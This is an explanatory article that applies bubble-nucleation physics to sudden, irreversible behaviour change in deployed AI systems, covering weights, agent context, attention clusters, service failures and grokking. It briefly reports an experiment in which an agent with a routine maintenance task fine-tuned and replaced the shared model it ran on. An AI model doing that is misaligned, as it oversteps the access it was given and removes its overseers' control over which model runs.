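# Bubble nucleation as a model for sudden, irreversible change in deployed AI systems

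## How a metastable state decays by forming a bubble

Bubble nucleation is the process by which a long-lasting state of matter changes suddenly, and usually permanently, into a more stable one. A small region of the new state forms by chance inside the old. If the region is large enough, it grows until it has replaced the old state everywhere it can reach. Physicists worked out the theory for freezing, boiling and condensation, and in the 1970s extended it to the quantum fields that fill empty space. Bubble nucleation is also a candidate model for deployed AI systems, where the worry is that behaviour will hold steady for a long time, then change abruptly and not change back. How well the model fits depends on which parts of the physical theory have counterparts in such systems. Those parts are easiest to identify in physics, where they have exact definitions and experimenters have measured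 several of them.

Ice is more stable than liquid water below 0 °C, yet clean water in a smooth container can stay liquid many degrees below that point for hours or longer. A knock or a speck of dust then turns this supercooled water to slush within seconds. Before that, the water was in a metastable state, one that survives small disturbances although a more stable state is available. Heated water can also be metastable. *False vacuum decay in the lab*, a plain-language account by physicists in Trento, Italy, describes distilled water that stays liquid above 100 °C until someone puts in a spoon or some salt, when it can vaporise explosively. Tap water rarely does this because impurities and flaws in the cup make it boil sooner.

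Both liquids last because forming the first small piece of the new state raises the free energy, a measure of energy that accounts for heat and disorder. The inside of an ice crystal has a lower free energy than the liquid it replaces, but its surface adds free energy because the molecules there fit neither the crystal nor the liquid properly. A very small crystal is almost all surface, so it melts again.

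The same reasoning applies to empty space. In physics, a field has a value at every point, much as air has a temperature at every point, and a vacuum is the state in which the field has its lowest energy. Some fields have two states with different energies that are both stable against small disturbances. Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, called the higher-energy state a false vacuum and worked out how it decays. Coleman compared this decay to the boiling of a superheated fluid, in which fluctuations keep producing small bubbles of vapour. Most shrink to nothing, but occasionally one is large enough to grow. In the false vacuum, quantum fluctuations take the place of thermal ones. Once the bubble forms, its wall accelerates almost immediately to nearly the speed of light, so anyone in its path would have practically no warning.

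Physicists take seriously the possibility that the universe itself could decay this way. *False vacuum decay* (Devoto, Devoto and colleagues, 2022) reviews calculations for the Higgs field. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the field's present state is not the one of lowest energy. The open question is how that state's expected lifetime compares with the age of the universe.

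### The critical bubble

Take a round bubble of the new state, of radius R, inside the old one. Its wall costs an energy σ for each unit of area; σ is the surface tension. Its interior releases an energy ε for each unit of volume converted. The quantity ε measures the drive, the steady push towards the new state, and in supercooled water it grows as the temperature falls. The bubble's total energy is then

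E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

Doubling the radius multiplies the cost by four and the gain by eight. For small R the cost wins and for large R the gain does, so the energy first rises with the radius and then falls without limit. The top of the rise is where the slope is zero: 8πRσ − 4πR²ε = 0, which gives

R_c = 2σ/ε, and, on putting this back into E(R), E_c = 16πσ³/(3ε²).

A bubble of radius R_c is the critical bubble, the smallest seed that grows instead of shrinking. Its energy E_c is the barrier, the energy a fluctuation must supply before the change can proceed on its own. At that radius, the wall adds 16πσ³/ε² to the bubble's energy and the interior offsets two thirds of it. As the drive ε weakens toward zero, both R_c and E_c grow without limit, so a metastable state with only very slightly higher energy than the stable state can last almost indefinitely.

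This barrier is different from the hill that separates two valleys in a drawing of an energy landscape. The height of that hill is the energy density of matter stuck halfway between the two states. A bubble needs enough energy to form a whole wall of such matter around a volume large enough for the bubble to grow. In Coleman's calculation, σ is the integral of the square root of twice the potential from one state to the other, so it depends on the hill's width as well as its height. In *Temperature driven false vacuum decay in coherently coupled Bose superfluids*, Sivasankar, Dalfovo and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the decay in their simulations is governed by the energy of the critical bubble rather than the height of the hill, and that nobody has a formula for that energy in their two-dimensional system.

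The droplet argument also assumes that the bubble's wall is thin compared with the bubble. Rozas Garcia and Hofmann (2025) recount in *Instanton theory and fluctuation corrections to the thermal nucleation rate* how Cahn and Hilliard, and later Langer, removed that assumption by treating each configuration of the whole field as one point in an energy landscape. The critical bubble is a mountain pass in this landscape. One way down from the pass leads to a shrinking bubble and the old state, and the only other way down leads to a growing bubble and the new state. Every other deformation raises the energy, except sliding the bubble sideways, which leaves the energy unchanged.

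### How fast it happens

Random disturbances supply the energy to reach the pass. In a warm fluid they are thermal, and temperature measures their strength. The chance of a fluctuation of energy E_c falls off exponentially with E_c, so the nucleation rate, the expected number of critical bubbles per unit of volume and time, has the form

Γ = A exp(−E_c/T),

with the temperature T in units of energy. Chemists know this shape as the Arrhenius law. The prefactor A collects everything else, and Rozas Garcia and Hofmann separate it into how fast a critical bubble grows once it exists, how many places it could have started in, and how much small distortions of its shape alter the odds. The formula holds only while T is well below E_c. When the two become comparable, the old state has no real protection and simply drifts away.

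While the rate stays constant, the chance that the old state has survived falls exponentially with time, and a state that has lasted for years has the same expected remaining lifetime as a new one. Predicting the decay in practice therefore depends almost entirely on knowing the rate, and so on knowing the barrier.

The exponential makes the rate extraordinarily sensitive. Suppose the barrier is 40 times the temperature. The surface tension enters the barrier as a cube, so a cut of 10% in σ multiplies the barrier by 0.729 and brings the ratio down to about 29. The rate then rises by a factor of exp(10.8), some 50,000. A sample that used to last a century on average would now last about 17 hours. Equal changes in the drive and in the temperature have smaller effects, though hardly small ones:

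| Change, starting from E_c/T = 40 | New E_c/T | Rate multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| surface tension σ down 10% | 29.2 | 50,000 |
| drive ε up 10% | 33.1 | 1,000 |
| temperature T up 10% | 36.4 | 40 |

This sensitivity makes lifetimes hard to predict. A 10% error in the surface tension, which would be acceptable in most measurements, leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

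Near absolute zero thermal fluctuations die out, and tunnelling takes over: the field passes through the barrier without ever having the energy to go over it. Coleman's rate per unit of volume is A exp(−B/ħ), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Callan and Coleman supplied the theory of the prefactor in *Fate of the false vacuum. II. First quantum corrections* (1977). To find B, Coleman treated time as a fourth dimension of space, so that the bubble becomes a four-dimensional ball. The sum has the same two terms as before, with the surface and volume of such a ball; in the notation of *On The Stability Of Non-Supersymmetric AdS Vacua* (2010), apart from the letter for the surface tension, it is

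B(ρ) = 2π²ρ³σ − (π²/2)ρ⁴ε.

Setting the slope to zero gives a radius ρ = 3σ/ε and an exponent B = 27π²σ⁴/(2ε³), valid when the wall is thin. This radius is 1.5 times that of the thermal critical bubble because of energy conservation. A thermal fluctuation takes energy from its warm surroundings, so it can stop at the top of the energy barrier, at 2σ/ε. Tunnelling has no outside source of energy, so the bubble has to appear on the far side of the barrier, at the radius where the energy of the wall and the energy released by the interior cancel exactly. Solving E(R) = 0 gives that radius as 3σ/ε. The exponent now depends on the fourth power of the surface tension, which makes the tunnelling rate even more sensitive to surface tension than the thermal rate.

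### Bulk, seeds and the spinodal

The formulas so far describe a chance fluctuation in the bulk of a clean, uniform sample. Outside the laboratory, this is often the slowest way for a metastable state to decay.

Decay usually starts faster at a seed, such as a speck of dust or a scratch in the cup, because the seed supplies part of the bubble's wall and less new wall has to form. Jenkins, Peiris and Pontzen (2025), in *Bubbles in a box*, calculated this effect for cold atoms held in a trap with hard sides. The Young equation, known from fluids, gives the angle θ at which the bubble's wall meets the side: cos θ is the tension between the old state and the side, minus the tension between the new state and the side, all divided by the tension of the bubble's own wall. In this system the difference between the first two tensions is negligible, so θ is a right angle and the bubble at the edge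 is half a bubble, with half the exponent. If the exponent is 40 in the interior, it is 20 at the edge, and each place on the edge is nearly 500 million times as likely to start the decay as a similar place in the interior. The interior has more places than the edge, but not 500 million times more, so the decay is still more likely to start at the edge. A square corner in a flat trap makes decay easier still, since a quarter of a bubble is enough there.

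Jenkins and colleagues ran simulations in which bubbles formed at the edge first, then prevented this by adding a "trench" of denser gas just inside the boundary. The trench stays in the old state much longer than the rest of the gas, so a bubble gets no advantage from touching it, and the decay has to start in the interior. Brown, Moss and Billam (2025), in *Mitigating boundary effects in finite temperature simulations of false vacuum decay*, found the same result for thermal nucleation in two designs, one with potassium atoms and one with rubidium. Boundary bubbles in their simulations needed about half the energy of whole ones, and the trench suppressed them. The problem did not arise in a third design, which used sodium.

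The calculated lifetime of a bulk metastable state can be far too long, as superfluid helium-3 shows. It has two superfluid phases, A and B, and theory predicts that supercooled A should last longer than the age of the universe. Rozas Garcia and Hofmann note that measured lifetimes are only hours. The usual explanation is that no one has isolated the liquid well enough from impurities and outside influences, such as ambient radiation, which is a known trigger. The theoretical model may also be at fault. *Magnetic Confinement of a Bubble of Supercooled 3He-A* describes a magnet built to make phase B favourable only in a region away from the container's walls, so that experimenters can look for any remaining intrinsic mechanism. Until such triggers are ruled out, a calculated bulk lifetime is only an upper limit and may be too high to be useful.

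The drive can also do the whole job without any rare event. Strengthen it far enough and the old state's valley becomes shallower, then flat, then vanishes. Physicists call the point where it vanishes the spinodal. Past it the old state no longer exists as a resting place, and the system moves to the new one however quiet its surroundings are. Rozas Garcia and Hofmann give the exact position for a superfluid whose atoms have two internal states. With a for the tilt of the landscape and c for the strength of the coupling between the two states, both as pure numbers, the metastable state disappears at

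a_c = (1 − c^(2/3))^(3/2).

Just short of the spinodal, the barrier shrinks as (a_c − a)^(5/4), so halving the remaining distance cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. The simple droplet formula, 16πσ³/(3ε²), becomes small for a large drive but never reaches zero, because it assumes a thin wall, and near the spinodal the wall is as thick as the bubble. The rate formula also fails there, because the barrier is no longer large compared with the temperature. A noisy system under a slowly rising drive will therefore flip somewhat before the spinodal, once the expected waiting time becomes shorter than the time the drive takes to rise appreciably.

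After the flip, the new state occupies a valley of its own, so the system stays there even when the drive returns to the value at which the two states are equally stable. To bring the old state back quickly, an experimenter has to push the drive nearly to the opposite spinodal. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and the two spinodals mark its limits.

### What laboratories have measured

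For most of its history, the theory of false vacuum decay had no direct experimental test, because no laboratory can come close to the energies that matter in cosmology. Zenesini, Berti and colleagues (2023) reported the first tabletop version of this decay in *Observation of false vacuum decay via bubble formation in ferromagnetic superfluids*, published in *Nature Physics* in January 2024. The Trento group cooled sodium atoms into a superfluid inside a long, thin trap. Each atom could occupy one of two internal states, "up" and "down". Because of collisions between the atoms, a nearly uniform gas of either kind had less energy than a mixture, as in a magnet. The order parameter, a single number used to identify which state the system is in, was the magnetisation, defined as the number of up atoms minus the number of down atoms, divided by the total.

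A microwave field coupled the two internal states. Its detuning, the difference between its frequency and the atoms' transition frequency, acted as the drive by setting which state had the lower energy. The experimenters put all the atoms in the up state while up had the lower energy. They then swept the detuning over 20 to 60 milliseconds until down had the lower energy, waited, and took a picture. Taking the picture ended the run, so they repeated the procedure up to ten times for each waiting time.

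Bubbles of down atoms appeared at the centre of the cloud at times that varied from run to run, and they were more common after longer waits. As the group varied the detuning over a range of roughly 100 hertz, the characteristic decay time went from a few milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. This is the exponential dependence the theory predicts, across two orders of magnitude. To see it, the group needed a magnetic field steady to a few tens of microgauss.

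The bubbles were thermal in origin, even though the medium was a quantum fluid. Quantum fluctuations should dominate in this gas below about 50 billionths of a kelvin. The sample was at 1.5 millionths of a kelvin, and Zenesini and colleagues estimated that even the cooler central region, where the bubbles formed, had an effective temperature about five times the threshold. The results call for some caution because they left the prefactor free in the fit, and their simulations matched the data quantitatively only after they rescaled the interaction strength and slightly shifted the detuning. The measured survival curve also starts flat before falling exponentially, whereas a process with a constant rate would fall exponentially from the start. Theorists have not yet explained the flat stretch.

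If heat drives the decay, the logarithm of the decay time should rise in a straight line with the barrier, and the line should be less steep for warmer gas. Cominotti, Baroni and colleagues (2025) tested this in the same laboratory in *Observation of Temperature Effects in False Vacuum Decay*. They sorted their results into seven temperature groups between 1 and 2.5 millionths of a kelvin, with about a hundred runs behind each data point. The slopes changed with temperature as predicted, the prefactor stayed constant within its error at about 0.8 milliseconds, and measurements from all the groups fell on one curve when plotted against barrier divided by temperature. The team tested only the proportionality, because one factor in the theoretical expression is not known precisely enough for this system to determine the absolute size of the barrier. They cannot yet study decay by quantum fluctuations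 alone, partly because they have no direct way to measure the temperature of the magnetisation.

Sivasankar and colleagues simulate the same system in two dimensions, with about 10,000 atoms in a square 25 micrometres across that has no edges. Bubbles form in unpredictable places and spread, and the decay rate again depends exponentially on temperature. Here too, the barrier and the prefactor are fitted.

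For tunnelling, the closest test uses single atoms in a ring. Chao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Probing false vacuum decay and bubble nucleation in a Rydberg atom array*, arranged 16 or 24 rubidium atoms, each either in its ground state or in a highly excited "Rydberg" state in which it strongly repels an excited neighbour. The two lowest-energy patterns alternate between these states around the ring, and laser light on every other atom gives one pattern a lower energy than the other. A bubble is a stretch of the ring in the lower-energy pattern. Its wall consists of its two ends, which together add energy V whatever the bubble's length, while every further atom lowers the energy by Δ. A bubble can therefore appear without breaking energy conservation when it is about V/Δ atoms long. That many atoms have to tunnel together, so the rate should fall exponentially as V/Δ grows.

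In the experiment, the order decayed exponentially at first, at the same rate in both rings. But when the team started from the plain alternating pattern, the measured rates departed from the predicted law at weak drive. They also started from the true ground state of the ring just before the drive comes on. This state decayed more slowly in the measurements, and in simulations it followed the law over four orders of magnitude with no adjustable parameters. The evidence for the clean exponential law therefore comes from simulation. The two starting states overlap closely and would be hard to distinguish with a coarse measurement, but only the second was properly metastable.

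Chao and colleagues also point out that a bubble cannot take over an isolated ring, because the energy its growth would release cannot leave the ring. A complete flip needs surroundings that absorb this energy, as well as a fluctuation to start it.

One-dimensional systems lack the central feature of the droplet argument, a bubble wall that grows with the bubble. Pavešić, Moss and Montangero (2026) make this objection in *False vacuum decay in a two-dimensional quantum spin system* and add that the quantum theory has had little experimental or numerical support. They simulated a quantum magnet on square lattices of up to 32 by 32 sites. The decay rate fell exponentially with one over the square of the drive, as the competition between perimeter and area requires. Short domains of the new state appeared and vanished in a regular oscillation, while domains above a threshold length only grew.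 Pavešić and colleagues interpret this threshold as an estimate of the critical bubble's size, probably an overestimate.

How the decay rate depends on drive and temperature is fairly well established, at least for thermal decay, but the rate's absolute size is not. Rozas Garcia and Hofmann describe the prefactor as still under debate, and they calculated it in full for the Trento type of superfluid to give experimenters a value to test. They also propose measuring bubble formation separately from bubble growth; analyses so far combine the two into a single decay time.

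### What the picture needs

To apply any of this to something other than a fluid or a field, one has to find counterparts there for five things.

- States. There must be at least two, each stable against small disturbances, and a measurable quantity that tells them apart. Stability is always relative to some span of time. The cold gases in these experiments are themselves metastable, as Schützhold (2025), in *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena*, remarks: the real ground state of rubidium or sodium would be a metallic solid, and the gas survives because three atoms seldom meet at once. Experimenters can ignore that decay because it is slow compared with the one they study.
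- An energy, or some other single quantity that the system tends to lower as it settles. The barrier is a difference between two values of it. Where no such quantity exists, the formulas for E_c have nothing to refer to.
- Noise that is random, has a definable strength, and is weak compared with the barrier. If it is too strong, the old state does not last long enough to count as a state.
- Local contact. Each part has to act mainly on its neighbours, so that a converted region can convert what lies next to it.
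- A surface between the two states, with a cost that grows more slowly than the gain from the interior. Where every part acts equally on every other, nothing is inside or outside and no critical radius exists. The parts then have to cross together, and the barrier rises with the size of the whole system.

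## Which parts of a deployed AI system could be metastable

Most of these AI systems run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network influences the others. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the usual account of training, in which the weights start out random and are adjusted step by step until the network responds usefully to its input. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, usually with far fewer examples. Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

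A model in use works from its context, which is the text it receives at that moment, made up of instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or stored notes. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, adding the result of each action to the context.

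A deployed system could hold a long-lasting state in its weights or its context. Groups of agents can also share one, such as a convention, and the ordinary software and people around the models can hold one too. The counterparts of the physical quantities in bubble nucleation differ from case to case.

| What changes | State | Noise | Drive | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, during training or an update | a range of weight values that gives the same behaviour | random choice of training examples | the training objective | no obvious counterpart |
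| Context, during a run | a lasting pattern in what the agent writes and does | sampling; varying replies from tools and people | instructions, pressure from users | the messages and notes the run carries |
| Shared state of many agents | the convention or opinion most of them hold | individual agents' deviations | a persistent minority, or a reward for one option | agents in contact with each other |
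| Surrounding software and people | normal service or overload | swings in traffic, faults, human error | load close to capacity | servers and users that depend on each other |

Volume is the weakest of these translations. A larger sample of fluid has more places where a critical bubble can form, and that bubble can then take over the whole sample. Running a thousand copies of an agent reproduces only the first effect. If each copy has the same small chance of flipping per hour, the first flip comes about a thousand times sooner than with a single copy. But copies that share nothing are like separate cups of water, where one can freeze while the rest stay liquid. A shared memory or message channel gives a flip a way to spread from one copy to the others.

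### Why fixed weights cannot decay in use

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Because its weights are frozen, the model learns nothing from its conversations, and until the next update users get the same model that the evaluators tested (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026).

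A deployed model's weights are frozen, so it does not move in weight space, the space with one axis for every weight. A metastable liquid decays because heat causes random fluctuations in it, and a fluctuation large enough to start the decay becomes more likely the longer the liquid is left. Frozen weights do not fluctuate, so barring a hardware fault, they cannot decay in use, however long the model runs, even if a small change to them would produce very different behaviour. A year of good behaviour therefore does not show that a high barrier in weight space kept the model stable, because its weights were never disturbed.

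Behaviour still varies because sampling is random and the context keeps changing, so an unlikely answer can turn up in any conversation. One such answer is not a flip, because the next conversation starts from the same weights and a fresh context. The deviation disappears when the conversation ends, much as a small bubble shrinks away, unless something carries it forward, such as a file of notes that the agent reads next time. A lasting change has to come from the context, from other agents or from an update.

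The memory features of commercial chatbots belong to the context. Transformer explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, stores information about a user in a separate database and looks it up when needed, and that a user's praise doesn't change its weights. Faults stored this way are easier to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* likewise describes saved memories and revised instructions as already common and comparatively reversible, and routine weight updates as the harder step.

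The weights change during updates, which can be frequent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use and says it produces a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights, every five hours, which would be about 1,750 a year. Each version stays fixed while it serves users, but successive versions trace a path through weight space, and users' behaviour supplies part of the noise and part of the drive along it. An update can also start inside the system. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which an agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the shared model it ran on. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) is also about models that edit their own weights.

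Continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it serves users, would constantly expose those weights to disturbance. The Oxford initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request, many of them with good reason. If the assistant learned from user satisfaction, it would gradually refuse less. Every objection pushes the same way, so this is a drive and does not depend on a rare event. In January 2026 the initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. Chance escapes over a barrier in weight space are therefore mainly a concern during training, where researchers have measured them.

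Users often cannot tell when a provider has updated a model, because providers disclose little about how often they do so. A change that looks spontaneous to users may come from a new model released under the old name.

### Patterns that last through a run

An agent's context can settle into a lasting pattern even when the model's weights are fixed. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies as agents without a task and told each agent it could do what it wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note for the next. The agents could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

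The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. For example, one agent running on OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote code for it and checked the code for bugs. In four, the agent experimented on its own behaviour, such as by trying to predict its next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro split their runs between experiments and philosophy, while Grok 4 had one run of each kind.

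A further test showed that much of the state is in the context. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave the history of every run to each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10. The ratings depended heavily on the history, whether or not they are evidence of experience. Grok 4, with the same weights, averaged 1.0 when it continued its own runs and 9.3 when it continued those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's average rose only from 1.0 to 3.7 on the same two sets of runs, so the context's effect also depends on the model reading it.

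These patterns are reasonable candidates for metastable states, but the runs do not establish a barrier. Measuring one requires counting how often the system leaves a state and seeing how that rate changes with more noise or a stronger drive. Szeider assigned each whole run to one pattern and reported no switches between patterns, so there are no escape times to analyse. Ten cycles are also too few to distinguish a state that resists change from one that changes slowly. Different runs of the same model ended in different patterns, but this does not show that any pattern is hard to leave. Similarly, a ball released on a hilltop may roll into either of two valleys, and how often it ends up in each depends on the release, not on how hard it would be to get out.

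The source of the noise in these runs is also uncertain. Szeider set the sampling temperature between 0 and 0.2. Grok 4 ran at zero and was the only model to show all three patterns; GPT-5 also ran at zero and showed one. The variation in Grok's runs presumably came from something else, perhaps differences in the operator's replies or small numerical differences in the provider's hardware. Sampling temperature did not measure the disturbances that mattered here, even though it shares a name with the T in the nucleation rate.

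A proper test would restart many runs from the middle of a pattern, disturb them with messages of varying strength, and record which ones returned to it. Szeider's account includes one accidental disturbance of this kind, when the operator challenged a connection that an Opus agent had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The agent switched from philosophical analogies to scientific theories for the next few cycles, but it still applied them to its own consciousness.

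### Clusters inside the model

Some researchers use "metastable" for a much briefer state, inside the computation that produces a single token. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes the vectors, weighting some more heavily than others for each token. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) reduces this process to equations for n points that attract each other on a sphere, with depth in the network representing time. A parameter β sets how much more strongly each point is attracted to nearby points than to distant ones.

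Given unlimited depth, the points almost always merge into one. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that, from suitable starting positions, they first gather into several tight clusters and stay there for a time of at least

T = (ε/n) exp((1 − α)β),

where ε is the size of the region each cluster starts in and α is the similarity of the two closest regions, with 1 meaning the same direction. For α = 0, raising β from 10 to 20 multiplies this minimum by about 22,000. In a simulation of five points on a circle with β = 4, two clusters had formed by about time 9 and lasted until at least time 356.

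These equations contain no noise, so the formula only resembles the Arrhenius law, with β as one over the temperature and 1 − α as the barrier. A point gives a weight of exp(β) to another point in its own cluster and at most exp(αβ) to one in a different cluster. The pull between clusters is therefore weaker by a factor of at least exp((1 − α)β), and they move together correspondingly slowly. In three or more dimensions, the energy landscape has no valley that could trap the points before they merge completely, so they are on an almost level slope with no barrier to cross.

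Even so, the energy stays nearly constant for a long time and then jumps when two clusters meet. A long quiet period followed by a sudden change therefore doesn't prove there was a barrier. These clusters also get closer to merging all the time, and their starting positions determine when they merge, whereas a supercooled liquid with a constant nucleation rate is no closer to freezing after an hour.

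*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) uses the term "nucleation". In its simplified model, small clusters form once β passes a threshold, because feedback amplifies small differences in similarity. This is closer to a system beyond its spinodal than to a metastable one that needs a critical bubble to change.

Trained models do form clusters, but the theory fits them less well. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a set of experiments posted in 2026, examined GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT, three older and fairly small families of models, on texts ranging from the Iliad to computer code. Tokens clustered in every model, and the clusters persisted across several layers. A trained ALBERT model run for 48 passes on a Wikipedia paragraph formed about 287 clusters, which lasted around five passes on average and 27 at most. An untrained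 ALBERT collapsed to a single point by about the third pass, so training seems to hold the clusters apart. In the theory, the energy can only rise from layer to layer, but it fell at least once in every trained model. The study gives no figure for how much slower merging is than clustering, because its method counts a fully collapsed model, which has stopped changing, as a set of long-lived clusters.

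None of these clusters lasts in the sense that matters for deployment. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and a pass through them ends when the model produces its next token. The pass involves no sampling, so the same text gives the same clusters each time, and repeated runs can't produce the spread of escape times that might let us infer a barrier.

### Metastable failures in software

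Engineers who run large computer services already use the term "metastable failure" for cases where a passing event overloads a system and feedback keeps it overloaded after the event ends. Bronson and colleagues set out the idea in 2021 using simplified examples from Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues looked for cases elsewhere.

Their simplest example is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores ready answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the service handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Most of them wait too long, and the users' software sends them again, which adds to the load. If the cache can refill only from answers that arrive in time, it stays almost empty and the overload continues even after the original fault is gone.

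Huang and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it copes with its normal load but a large enough overload would become permanent. Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. In the group's experiments, systems were vulnerable to different degrees, and whether one failed also depended on the size and duration of the trigger. Load thus resembles the drive in nucleation, since the closer a system runs to its limit, the smaller the trigger needed to make it fail. The system also shows hysteresis, in that returning the load to normal does not restore it, because the normal load already exceeds the level from which it can recover. In over 55% of the cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

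Researchers collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by searching hundreds of public incident reports and adding one case from inside Twitter. The failures included at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures, and the longest lasted over three days. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers relied partly on their own judgement to classify the failures.

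Engineers call a system metastable when it is stuck in a bad state that persists after its cause has gone. In the worry about AI, the metastable state is the good behaviour, which might decay into bad behaviour. By the physical definition, the closer match in engineering would be a vulnerable service that still works normally. The triggers of these engineering failures also differ from those of nucleation. About 45% were engineers' errors or hidden bugs and about 35% were surges in load. These are mostly identifiable events, whereas a critical bubble forms when countless small disturbances occasionally add up.

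Engineers can start to assess the danger to such services in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulation to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Prediction is easier because load and capacity can be measured in the same units. An agent's notes could sustain a fault in a similar way if the agent recorded a mistake, read it back in the next cycle and acted on it again. But notes have no agreed measure of load or capacity, so these methods cannot be applied to them directly.

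## Barrier crossing measured during training

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights at each step to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. A different batch would produce a slightly different change, and this noise could carry the network over a barrier in weight space.

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to explain grokking, in which a network generalises suddenly, long after it has memorised its training examples. A typical task is addition modulo a prime number, where only the remainder counts. The network soon gets nearly all its training examples right but does little better than guessing on unseen examples. After a long period of training with no visible progress, its accuracy on the unseen examples rises abruptly to nearly 100%.

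From outside, this resembles supercooled water suddenly freezing, but a long wait and a jump can occur without a barrier, as they did when clusters merged in self-attention. Better evidence of a barrier would be escape times that vary between runs from the same starting point and lengthen exponentially as the noise weakens.

### A trap built on purpose

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) looked for these signs in a network small enough to analyse exactly. It has three layers and 170 weights, and it is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix. The data contain two independent patterns linking inputs to outputs, here called features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8.

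Training lowers the network's loss, a number that combines its error with a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. For a feature of true strength a, which the network has so far learned with strength x, the loss is

E(x) = ½(x − a)² + (3r/2)x^(2/3),

where r sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the error. The second follows from the three layers: three weights, one per layer, have to multiply to x, and the penalty is smallest when each equals x^(1/3). Their squares then add up to 3x^(2/3), and the penalty is r/2 times that sum.

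This loss has nearly the same form as the bubble's energy. Expanded and without its constant, it is (3r/2)x^(2/3) − ax + ½x². A droplet's surface area also grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, and the energy it releases grows in proportion to the volume. When x is small, the last term is negligible, so x corresponds to the volume, r to the surface tension and a to the drive. Without that term, the barrier is r³/(2a²), which has the same form as the bubble's barrier, 16πσ³/(3ε²), where σ is the surface tension and ε the drive. Training tends to erase a feature the network has learned only faintly and to strengthen one past the critical size. With only two layers, the penalty is proportional to x and the barrier disappears.

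Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network with a penalty just above 0.36, at which it loses the weaker feature, and then lowered the penalty to 0.32. The network then took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) to recover the feature, which it did abruptly, whereas a network with random starting weights learned both features at 0.32 in about 10 epochs. A network that had lost both features needed more than 7,000 epochs to recover the first and more than 10,000 to recover both. This is hysteresis, because lowering the penalty did not promptly restore the features that the higher penalty had removed.

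The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the noise should be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If this ratio acts as a temperature, the logarithm of the escape time should increase linearly with its inverse, the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner timed escapes at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

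That supports escape by noise, but less strongly than the figure suggests, because the batch size stayed at 64 and a lower learning rate slows all of training, with or without a barrier. If the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five settings would still have an R² of 0.91. The 5,500 epochs are not a point on the line, because the trapping runs used a learning rate of 0.08, 16 times the highest in this test.

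The size of the barrier is much less certain. Ersoy and Wiesner give a height of 0.003 along the lowest path out of the trap, but the slope of their line implies 0.15, with an uncertainty of 0.05. They attribute the fiftyfold gap to the many other directions in which the network can move. However, the correction they derive is proportional to the temperature, so it becomes a constant when the rate formula divides it by the temperature. That constant belongs in the prefactor, so it can shift the line up or down but can't make it steeper.

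The lower figure is also doubtful. With r = 0.32 and a = 0.8, the loss above has its barrier at x ≈ 0.09 with a height of about 0.03, whereas the paper places the barrier at 0.41. The trap and the state with both features have equal loss at r ≈ 0.295, so at r = 0.32 the formula gives the trap a slightly lower loss. That would make the trap the more stable state, which conflicts with the paper's description and with where its runs ended. The simplified loss explains why a barrier exists, but it does not reliably give the barrier's size in the trained network.

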